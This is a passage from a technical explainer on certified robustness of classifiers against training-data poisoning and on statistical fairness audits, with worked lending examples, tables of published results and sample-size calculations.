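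On three small datasets, the researchers allowed one label to be flipped and checked the program's results by trying every eligible label. In the German credit data, a single flip could change the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and the program found all 38. On four larger datasets, it found counterfactual datasets for 9% to 22% of people, while choosing labels at random or by ordinary similarity succeeded for 2.5% to 7.5%. The search took an average of 15 seconds per person on COMPAS and 196 seconds on Adult, most of it spent on retraining.

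If the program finds a counterfactual dataset for a prediction, that prediction cannot be certified. For the network trained on the German credit data, no sound method could certify more than 79% of those 182 predictions against even one flipped label. The program itself cannot certify any prediction, because a prediction may still be unstable when the search fails.

### Bounding everything a network could have learned

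A network's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient on a batch of records, which measures how changing each parameter would affect the error on those records. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, track the range of values each parameter could take during training. For example, if a parameter is between 0.50 and 0.60, the permitted changes to the data could put its gradient anywhere from −0.2 to 0.1, and the learner subtracts a tenth of the gradient, then the new range is 0.49 to 0.62. After the last step, the ranges contain the parameters of every network the attacker could have produced. If all parameter values within these ranges lead to the same decision for an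 applicant, the software certifies that decision.

The attacker may alter up to n records in every batch. The check can cover an attacker who changes each record by a limited amount, or one who adds and removes records freely. If the attacker can add any record, the learner must cap each record's gradient, because otherwise one invented record could move a parameter by any amount.

The networks in the experiments ranged from one with a single layer of 50 neurons to a larger one that steers a car, where the researchers retrained only the final layers. In another test, they took a network that could already recognize some diseases in retinal scans and retrained one layer of 100 neurons to recognize another. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. Certified accuracy, the share of test scans that the network provably classifies correctly whatever the attacker does, stayed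 above the network's accuracy before retraining until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, or 10%. That is far more than Antidote-P can handle, but the attacker could influence only the retrained layer.

The extra computing time was modest in most tests. A training step took 0.25 seconds instead of the 0.12 seconds of ordinary training on electricity data, and 53 seconds instead of 42 for the driving network. On the retinal scans, a step took almost ten times as long (0.96 seconds instead of 0.10).

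The main weakness is again that the ranges are too wide, because they allow every parameter to take its worst value at once, which no single attack could achieve. To get useful results, a developer often has to train with larger batches or for fewer rounds than usual. In a test on handwritten digit images with flipped labels, the method never did better than a vote among 3,000 separately trained models.

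Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the method to any property of the trained network. Let J be a number that measures the property and Θ a set that contains all the parameters an attacker could produce. Then:

> largest J over all permitted datasets ≤ largest J over all parameters in Θ

J could be the demographic parity gap on a trusted sample, so in principle the method can certify group fairness directly. The certificate would be useful only if Θ were small enough. The method covers limited changes to records, removals and replacements. It can also describe Θ more precisely by recording how the parameters vary together instead of giving each one a separate range, but this takes more computing time.

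The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't affect the network's starting parameters, the order of the records, or settings such as the batch size. A lender that retrains with the records in a new random order would need a new certificate.

### Exact training steps

The method in Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, produces tighter ranges by giving each training step to an optimization program. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a and b are both between 0 and 2, and a network calculates

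> max(0, a − b) − max(0, a + b)

The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 4, so subtracting the ranges gives a result between −4 and 2. But a − b is never larger than a + b when b is at least 0, so the result is never above 0. The optimization program accounts for this relationship and gives the correct range of −4 to 0.

The researchers tested the method on a survey of 714 older adults, using a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict how often people visit a doctor. Some people had not answered questions about their mental health. The software certified 98.6% of test predictions against any answers they might have given. The share was 95.8% when it allowed for missing answers to all questions, and 91.5% when it instead allowed for people having rated their mental health one grade too high. However, the network was right for only 56.3% of people, even if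 all the survey answers were accurate.

Exact steps are slow, taking 19 seconds for one pass through an artificial dataset of only 100 training points, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for simple ranges. They helped most when the permitted errors were larger, with a certified accuracy of 81.4% compared with about 70% for the faster methods. Widening the layers from 20 neurons to 30 made the first pass nearly six times slower. Even this method returns to separate ranges after each step, because exact bounds for all of training are infeasible in general, even for small networks.

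Lorenz and colleagues say their method could check fairness, but their experiments cover only single predictions. A lender could not yet use the method to certify the gap between two groups in a realistic lending model.

### Stable decisions can still be unfair

A stable decision can still be unfair, because honest data can also produce an unfair model. Meyer and her co-authors point out that Antidote-P can certify that a person will always get the wrong prediction. A model that approves everyone is perfectly stable, so a high share of certified decisions may only mean that the model makes little use of its data.

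The earlier two-town example shows why these certificates don't contradict the impossibility theorems. Overwriting at most about 100 records would turn honest data from either town into the lender's dataset, so the software has to consider both towns' data. A learner that follows its data would return classifier A for one town and classifier B for the other.

These classifiers disagree about applicants at branches 3 and 4, so sound software can't certify those decisions. It may still certify the decisions at branches 1 and 2, where the classifiers agree. The theorems show that no learner can guarantee a small excess gap in both towns, but they don't rule out software that sometimes gives no answer.

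If the learner instead ignores its data and always returns classifier A, the software can correctly certify every decision as stable, even in Town B, where A is the less accurate and less fair of the two classifiers.

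## Can guarantees for single predictions be added up into one for groups?

Guarantees for single predictions can be combined into one for groups, but the result is usually weak. A lender can assume that an attacker would reverse every uncertified decision whose reversal widens the gap between two groups. This gives a valid upper limit on the gap, but a loose one, because a single attack can rarely reverse all those decisions at once. The limit is loosest when one group is small and has few certified decisions.

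The certificates for decision trees and the bounds on a network's parameters follow the learner's calculations step by step. Two other methods, voting and added noise, require much less knowledge of how the learner works.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training records into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents. An attacker who adds or deletes one record therefore changes one part, and at most one vote. Overwriting a record is a deletion plus an addition, so it can change two votes.

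Suppose a lender trains 101 models, and 70 vote to approve an applicant while 31 vote to refuse. Each added or deleted record can at worst turn one approval into a refusal, which cuts the lead of 39 by two. After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 50 and the approval stands, but a 20th could reverse it. The certificate covers 19 additions or deletions, or 9 overwritten records, since overwriting a record counts as a deletion and an addition. In general, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes protects a decision against k changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) stresses that this argument does not assume clean training data.

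If the attacker can only flip labels, the lender can assign records to parts without looking at their labels, so each flip affects only one vote. Every model can also learn from all the records with their labels removed. Levine and Feizi tested both versions on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many changes the vote provably withstands while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly:

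| Images | Attacker may | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Add or delete records | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | Add or delete records | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or delete records | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or delete records | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
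| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Training more models gives more votes but leaves less data for each model, which limits the corruption rate that voting can handle. An attacker who overwrites a fraction α of n records can change 2αn votes, so a decision needs a lead of more than 4αn votes to withstand the attack. The lender therefore needs more than 4αn models, which leaves fewer than 1/(4α) records for each. This is fewer than 25 records per model at α = 1%, and fewer than five at α = 5%. With a minority share of 20%, five records include one minority member on average. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the limit doesn't depend on n.

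The limit assumes that one false record is always enough to change a model's vote. In the example with 101 models, an attacker must change 20 votes to reverse the approval. If each approving model changes its vote only after three label flips, the attacker needs 60 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the fewest flips that would change each model's vote, then use these numbers to find the fewest total flips that would reverse the result. On CIFAR-10, ten models analyzed this way withstood more flips than 1,000 models analyzed without any assumptions about them.

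### Adding noise to the training data

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use random errors to drown out deliberate ones. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every training label with probability q, and taking the majority answer. A few flips by an attacker make little difference among so many random ones. If a share p of the classifiers agree on a decision, it provably withstands r flips as long as

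> r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)))

With 99% agreement, the formula certifies a decision against 4 flips at q = 30% and 19 flips at q = 40%. But noisier labels also make the classifiers disagree more, and if agreement falls to 70% at q = 40%, the formula certifies the decision against only one flip. A slower calculation in the same paper certifies about twice as many flips as this formula.

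Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the repeated training by using linear regression. Its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, so they could bound p directly. They tested the method on 1,800 training photos of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of test photos, an attacker could change an ordinary classifier's prediction with at most 23 label flips. The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to classify 81.3% of test photos correctly despite any 23 flips.

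The most general version so far is *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026). It trains multiple models, each on a random sample of the records, and can add noise to the features, the labels and the case being classified. It then uses f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, to calculate how far an attacker could shift the distribution of these noisy samples. It certifies a prediction if no shift of that size could change the models' majority answer.

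Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are false and each model trains on 50 records drawn at random, with repeats allowed. About 60% of the models then train on no false records. Even if the attacker controls the votes of all the others, the share of votes for approval can move by only about 40 points, so an approval with 90% of the votes is safe. If the attacker can change each record only slightly, adding noise hides part of the change and strengthens the certificate.

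In one test of Rose and Oprea's method, the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and the attacker could make small changes to 2% of the training images and to the test image. The method still had a certified accuracy of over 45%, while an earlier method that added noise without sampling had none once the attacker could change more than 0.5% of the training images. However, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50% on this task. Rose and Oprea's method certifies only single predictions, and it takes a lot of computation, requiring 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

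### Counting the uncertified decisions

Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend such certificates for decisions about loans and parole, because each person gets a guarantee of their own. A guarantee for a group also has to account for the people who did not get one. Suppose a lender has certified what it can for 1,000 people whose true group it knows:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
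| Approved | 400 (50%) | 90 (45%) |
| Uncertified approvals | 40 | 30 |
| Uncertified refusals | 40 | 30 |

The demographic parity gap is 5 points. To widen it as much as possible, an attacker would turn the 40 uncertified majority refusals into approvals, raising the majority's rate to 440 of 800 (55%). The attacker would also turn the 30 uncertified minority approvals into refusals, lowering the minority's rate to 60 of 200 (30%). The gap would then be 25 points. In general, the gap in favor of the majority is at most

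> current gap + (uncertified majority refusals / majority size) + (uncertified minority approvals / minority size)

The lender should also check the other direction. The attacker could bring the majority's rate to 45% and the minority's to 60%, a gap of 15 points in the minority's favor, so the worst case is still 25 points.

Accuracy can fall by at most 14 points, because only 140 of the 1,000 decisions are uncertified. Widening the gap by 20 points takes only 70 reversals, which lowers accuracy by at most 7 points. If half of the reversed decisions were originally wrong, accuracy would not change.

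The limit on accuracy depends only on the total number of uncertified decisions, but the limit on the gap also depends on which group they are in. In each row below, 140 decisions are uncertified and half of those in each group are approvals:

| Uncertified in the majority | Uncertified in the minority | Accuracy falls by at most | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (17.5%) | 0 | 14 points | 13.8 points |
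| 112 (14%) | 28 (14%) | 14 points | 19 points |
| 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 14 points | 25 points |
| 0 | 140 (70%) | 14 points | 40 points |

A decision about someone in the minority moves that group's approval rate four times as far as a decision about someone in the majority moves theirs, so the bound is weakest when the uncertified decisions are concentrated in the minority. If a group has no certified decisions, as happened to Black people in one of the decision tree tests, its approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

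Voting may itself produce such a difference. If the lender splits 1,000 records, 20% of them from the minority, among 101 models, about 14 models will get no minority records. Their predictions for minority applicants will be based only on majority data, which could make the votes on those applicants closer.

The equal opportunity gap is measured over smaller groups, so each uncertified decision can change it more. In the lender's original table, 100 minority applicants would repay, so each uncertified approval among them could widen the gap by one percentage point.

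The 25-point limit covers all the models that the permitted changes to the training data could have produced. The model the lender already has shows a gap of 5 points on these 1,000 people, whatever happened to its training data. The lender can use the limit to judge how much damage an attacker could do the next time it trains a model, or how different the gap might have been with honest data. Extending the limit from these 1,000 people to the population also requires allowing for sampling error.

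### One attack on everyone

The counting bound is pessimistic because it lets the attacker use a different set of false records against each person. Levine and Feizi note that their test results make this assumption. In reality, the lender trains on one dataset, so one set of false records has to do all the damage. Here is a small example with three models and three applicants:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Decision |
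|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant X | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Applicant Y | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Applicant Z | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

An attacker who can add one record can control one model. Each applicant would lose the loan if either of the two models that approve them changed its vote, so none of the three decisions can be certified. But one applicant keeps the loan whichever model the attacker controls. Controlling model 1, for example, reverses the decisions on X and Z but not on Y. The counting bound allows for three reversals, but only two are possible.

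A collective certificate limits how many predictions one attack can change at the same time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute this number with an optimization program that searches for the most damaging set of models to control. They tested 20 voting models on two datasets, each with about 35,000 training records and 10,000 test cases:

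| Data | Records added or deleted | Predictions without their own certificate | Most that one attack can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 401 | 282 |
| Bank | 3 | 2,924 | 2,730 |
| Bank | 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |
| Electricity | 1 | 142 | 85 |
| Electricity | 4 | 539 | 392 |

On the Bank data, the advantage shrank from 30% to 5% as the attacker's budget grew. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations, so one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions. The attacks are also very small, since five records are about 0.014% of the training data.

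The advantage can be much larger. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studied graph neural networks, which classify each item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. In a test on linked research papers, the networks learned from 20 labeled papers, and the attacker could flip four labels. No prediction could be certified individually, but the collective certificate showed that any single attack would leave more than 40% of predictions unchanged. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks but becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labels.

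Later work covers more complicated voting schemes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens single certificates by using each record to train several models, a method called *Finite Aggregation*. Ooi's *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* extends collective certificates to such schemes. In tests on images, collective certificates covered up to 14% more test cases than Levine and Feizi's single certificates.

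A limit on the total number of changed predictions helps less with fairness than with accuracy. Suppose a collective certificate shows that one attack can change at most 40 of the lender's 140 uncertified decisions. This lowers the largest possible fall in accuracy from 14 points to 4. But the attacker could use 30 of those changes to reverse minority approvals, widening the gap by half a point each, and the other 10 to reverse majority refusals, widening it by an eighth of a point each. The certificate therefore still allows the gap to grow by about 16 points, compared with 20 without it.

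A better optimization program would maximize the gap itself. It would count each reversed majority refusal as 1/800 and each reversed minority approval as 1/200, and search for the single attack with the highest total. This would be a small change, since Chen and colleagues already count only correct predictions to bound accuracy, but no published work appears to have made it.

### Certifying the gap directly

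Smoothing can also apply to a group measure instead of to each person's prediction. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ELEGANT, which takes a trained graph neural network and a ceiling on the gap between two groups of people. An attacker can change the details and links of some of those people. ELEGANT adds random noise to the same details and links many times, checking each time whether the network's gap stays below the ceiling.

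If most noisy versions pass, the majority result provably stays the same for every change up to a certain size. For changes to people's details alone, that size is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of versions that pass and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certificate covers any combination of changes that moves the details a straight-line distance of up to 1.16. A similar calculation covers added and deleted links.

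Dong and colleagues tested ELEGANT on three kinds of network and three datasets. These are the results for one common kind, the graph convolutional network, with the demographic parity gap as the measure. The last column shows the share of randomly chosen test groups for which ELEGANT could certify the ceiling:

| Data | Accuracy without and with ELEGANT | Gap without and with ELEGANT | Test groups certified |
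|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 59.6%, 58.2% | 37.4 points, 3.5 points | 96.3% |
| Recidivism | 90.5%, 89.6% | 10.1, 9.6 | 96.0% |
| Credit default | 65.8%, 65.2% | 11.1, 7.3 | 92.7% |

The gaps fell partly because ELEGANT tries many noisy versions and returns the predictions with the smallest gap. The certificate guarantees only the ceiling, which may be much higher than these gaps. In tests under attack, Dong and colleagues set the ceiling 50% above the ordinary network's gap, so a gap of 37.4 points would give a ceiling of 56 points. The German credit network was also less accurate than approving everyone, which is right for about 70% of the borrowers in that dataset.

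ELEGANT assumes that the attacker changes the graph after training has finished, so it does not protect against data poisoning. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers training labels and links that an attacker has altered, but it certifies single predictions rather than a gap between groups.

No published method appears to turn certificates for single predictions into a tested certificate for a group measure under data poisoning. Rose and Oprea's review of certified defenses includes methods for single predictions and for overall accuracy, but none for group fairness.

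The mathematics of smoothing allows such a certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that their theory works for any procedure with a yes-or-no result. Training a model and checking whether its gap is below 10 points is such a procedure. By their formula, if 99% of models trained with 30% label noise pass this check, at least half would still pass after any four label flips. But the lender would have to train many models on very noisy labels, which would probably make them less accurate. It would also need a trusted sample to measure each model's gap, and it could instead use that sample to directly test the model it plans to use.

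## Can the finished model be certified on data the attacker did not touch?

The finished model can be certified if the lender can get a large enough trusted sample. False training records may have made the classifier unfair, but they cannot distort an audit that compares the two groups' approval rates on honest records.

Konstantinov and Lampert note that their impossibility results assume the learner has only one dataset, of unknown quality. In the two-town proof, the lender's data look the same in either town, but a trusted sample would come from whichever town is real. Auditing the model on that sample also requires no limit on α, no attacker model and no particular hypothesis class. However, the lender has to know which records are honest, which it would not need to know if it relied on an honest majority of sources.

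### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the classifier is fixed and the lender draws n people at random from one group. The observed approval rate is then an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average is off by ε or more:

> P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), the sample size stated in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026). To have 95% confidence in both groups' rates at once, the lender can set δ, the chance of failure, to 2.5% for each rate. If ε is 5 percentage points, n is ln(80)/0.005, or about 880 people per group.

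This number does not depend on the size of the population or the complexity of the classifier. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) argues for counting the sample by group because a large sample can still contain too few minority members. If the minority is 5% of the population, the lender needs about 17,500 random draws to get 880 minority members on average. If it can sample each group separately, it needs only 1,760 people.

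Knowing both rates within 5 points fixes the gap only within 10. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the rates gives a smaller margin. With n₀ minority members and n₁ majority members, it is

> √( ½ · ln(2/δ) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) )

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Trusted sample | Minority members | Majority members | Margin on the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
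| 1,000 people, 20% minority | 200 | 800 | 10.7 points |
| 880 people from each group | 880 | 880 | 6.5 points |
| 17,500 people, 5% minority | 875 | 16,625 | 4.7 points |
| 100,000 people, 5% minority | 5,000 | 95,000 | 2.0 points |

If the lender's original 1,000 applicants were a trusted sample, the 15-point gap measured on them would certify that the true gap is at most 26 points.

These margins shrink toward zero as the sample grows, but the margin for manipulated data stays at 16.8 points for a 5% minority when α is 1%. So 17,500 trusted records give a smaller margin than a billion records of which 1% may be false.

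An auditor doesn't need to see inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) estimated the demographic parity gaps of small classifiers trained on artificial data. More data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access to the classifiers did.

### Certifying many groups

A lender may want to check groups such as older Black women as well as two large ones. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that covers many groups at once and needs only the model's predictions on held-out data. It draws many new samples from the held-out data, with repeats allowed. For each sample, it recalculates every group's result and records the largest deviation from the original results, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the margins of error for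 all the groups.

They also adapted the method to flag groups that a model treats badly. On COMPAS data for 6,781 people, they checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average. The method limits the expected share of flags that are wrong to 10%. Both guarantees are approximate for finite samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size, but it requires about 1,550 people per group to estimate all 58 rates at once with a 5-point margin on each.

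Some audits use "certification" in a weaker sense. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if zero lies inside the confidence interval for each group's disparity. A model can pass this test because the sample is too small to reveal a problem. With 50 minority and 200 majority applicants, Hoeffding's margin is 21 points, so a measured gap of 15 points is consistent with a true gap of zero, but also with one of 36 points. A certificate should report the 36-point figure.

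*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that comparing a model's measured fairness with a fixed threshold did not consistently identify unfair treatment, and recommends tests that account for group size.

### Equal opportunity also needs correct labels

An audit of demographic parity needs only each person's group and the classifier's decision. For equal opportunity, the lender must also know who would repay, and only those people count toward the sample. In the lender's population, minority members who would repay are 10% of applicants, so finding 880 of them takes about 8,800 random draws. If the minority is 5% of the population and half of its members would repay, finding 880 takes about 35,000 draws.

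*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the chance that a biased record shows a negative label for someone whose true label is positive. Estimating that chance for one group to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 184 members of the group whose true label is known to be positive.

Correct labels are expensive in lending because the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To learn this, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including some the classifier would refuse, and wait to see who repaid.

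Estimated labels are a poor substitute because their errors bias the result no matter how large the sample is. Suppose a random third of the labels in the lender's table are wrong. The people labeled as repaying then include many defaulters, most of whom the classifier refuses. The measured approval rates fall to about 72% for the majority and 57% for the minority, so the equal opportunity gap appears to be 15 points when it is 10.

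### What to do if the model fails

An audit certifies a given model but does not produce a fair one. If the audit shows that the lender's classifier has a gap of 15 points, the lender still has to find a better classifier.

The lender could train several classifiers and test them all. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of classifiers, so testing 100 takes about 1,800 people per group instead of 880 for one. The lender must fix all 100 before looking at the trusted sample. If it uses each result to adjust the next classifier, the calculation no longer holds and the lender needs fresh data. It should also measure accuracy, since a classifier that approves everyone would pass the fairness audit. The 100 may not include one that is both fair and accurate, particularly if they all come from the same manipulated data.

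### Training with a small clean dataset

The lender can also use trusted data during training. An early example is *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which trains a classifier alongside two other models, called discriminators. One learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's decision. The other learns to distinguish training records carrying the classifier's predictions from clean records carrying their true labels.

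The classifier learns to predict the training labels while making both discriminators fail. If the first can't guess the group, approval rates are equal across groups. If the second can't tell the records apart, the classifier's predictions resemble unmanipulated labels. The second discriminator also helps weight the training records, so that those resembling the clean ones count for more.

Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would most reduce accuracy. The clean set was 10% of the size of the training data in the artificial experiment and 5% for COMPAS and Adult. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' approval rates:

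| Data | Learner | Clean training data | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Fairness constraint | 80.6% accurate, ratio 0.82 | 76.0%, 0.83 |
| Artificial | FR-Train | 80.7%, 0.82 | 81.4%, 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Fairness constraint | 68.2%, 0.78 | 61.2%, 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Label bias correction | 67.1%, 0.87 | 67.1%, 0.84 |
| COMPAS | FR-Train | 67.6%, 0.84 | 67.0%, 0.85 |
| Adult | Fairness constraint | 82.6%, 0.83 | 80.1%, 0.74 |
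| Adult | FR-Train | 82.4%, 0.83 | 80.9%, 0.85 |

FR-Train lost little accuracy and no fairness. On COMPAS, though, it did only about as well as label bias correction, an older method that reweights records and uses no clean data. When Roh and colleagues reran FR-Train on poisoned data with ten random seeds, its accuracy averaged 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult, slightly below the figures in the table.

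In the artificial experiment, a clean set of 5% was enough, but one of 0.1% made the results worse unless the researchers reduced its influence. To build the clean sets for COMPAS and Adult, they paid online workers three cents per answer to guess each person's label and averaged up to 11 answers. These labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. They helped FR-Train, but they would be too unreliable to use in an equal opportunity audit.

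FR-Train has no worst-case proof. Its two theorems show that the discriminators measure the intended statistical dependence, but do not limit what an attacker can do. The group-flipping attack by Jo and colleagues later more than doubled FR-Train's fairness gap.

An audit on data the attacker did not touch can certify the fairness of a particular trained model, even if its training data was poisoned. Roh and colleagues trained FR-Train on poisoned data and report its decisions on clean Adult test data for 3,453 women and 7,178 men. The model predicts a high income for 16.8% of the women and 14.2% of the men, a gap of 2.6 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, so if these people are a random sample that played no part in building the model, the true demographic parity gap is at most 5.4 points with 95% confidence.

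The same data show a large equal opportunity gap. Among people with high incomes, the model approves 71% of the women but only 37% of the men, and the gap is at least 26 points even after subtracting the margin. Because FR-Train was equalizing approval rates in this experiment and a far smaller share of the women had high incomes, the small gap in approval rates came with a large gap in equal opportunity.

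### When the population changes

A certificate based on a trusted sample covers the population the sample came from, but the lender may later serve a different one. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a certificate that bounds the model's loss, for example its error rate, on every "fair" population within a set distance of the original. A population is "fair" here if positive labels are equally common in every group.

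They measure distance by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. In the simpler version of the problem, only the sizes of the four cells defined by group and label may change, and the people within each cell stay the same. Let p be a cell's original share of the population and E the model's error rate in it. In the new population, the cell's share is k·r, where k is the share of its group and r the share of its label. The largest error within distance ρ (rho) is the solution to this problem:

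> maximize the sum of k·r·E over all cells, subject to the sum of √(p·k·r) being at least 1 − ρ²

With two groups and two labels, there are only two unknowns, the minority's share and the share of people with positive labels.

The lender's classifier misclassifies 20% of minority members who would repay and 10% of people in each of the other three cells. The worst population therefore has more minority members who would repay. At ρ = 0.1, the minority's share rises from 20% to about 30%, the share of people who would repay rises from 60% to 65%, and the overall error rises from 11% to 12%.

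The 12% limit applies to error, not to the gap between groups. The equal opportunity gap is 10 points in all of these populations, because changing the sizes of the cells doesn't change the approval rates within them. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in every cell of a fair population, the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps there are also at most ε. For the lender, this gives a limit of 20 points, which is valid but twice the actual equal opportunity gap.

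The certificate also does not cover the lender's own population, in which 62.5% of the majority and 50% of the minority would repay. The nearest fair population is at a distance of about 0.036, so a certificate with a smaller ρ covers no population.

In the harder version, the people within each cell may change too. The software then needs the average and variance of the model's loss in each cell. It divides the possible values of the two unknowns into a fine grid and solves a small optimization problem for each square. The experiments used about 40,000 squares. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the size of the model, but the bound is looser.

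Kang and colleagues calculated both bounds for a small neural network trained on Adult. They compared it with an imaginary model that has the same overall error, 14.8%, in every cell:

| Distance ρ | Only cell sizes change: network | Only cell sizes change: equal-error model | Anything may change: network | Anything may change: equal-error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
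| 0.2 | 24.3% | 14.8% | 41.4% | 40.7% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 14.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

The bound clearly separates the two models when only cell sizes change. If anything may change, the two models' bounds differ by less than one point, so the certificate provides almost no information about fairness.

In principle, the harder version also covers data poisoning if we treat the manipulated data as the original population and the true distribution as a nearby one. If 1% of the records are false, the Hellinger distance between the two is at most 0.1, and the error bound for the Adult network is 27.4%, provided that the true distribution is fair in the required sense. But 1% of false records can change a fixed model's error rate by at most one percentage point, which gives a tighter bound of 15.8%. The Hellinger bound is looser because it also allows for far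 larger changes than the attacker could make.

A lender worried about changes in its applicant pool could bound the demographic parity gap more simply. If no event's probability changes by more than 2 points within either group, each group's approval rate changes by at most 2 points, so the gap changes by at most 4. The lender can add those 4 points to its audit result.

### What the audit data must be like

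All of these audits depend on data that are clean, representative and unknown to the model's owner until the model is final. If 1% of the supposedly trusted records are false, the attacker regains the same margin, which is 4.8 points for a 20% minority. People missing from the data matter even more. Suppose the audit finds approval rates of 60% and 45% but misses a tenth of each group. If the classifier would approve all the missing majority members and refuse all the missing minority members, the true gap is 23.5 points instead of 15.

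The third condition is necessary because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the sample. A lender checking its own model can ensure this by drawing the sample after training. An outside auditor has to make sure that the owner neither chose the data nor saw them in advance. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) show that when these conditions fail, an unfair model can pass an audit, even one backed by cryptographic proofs.
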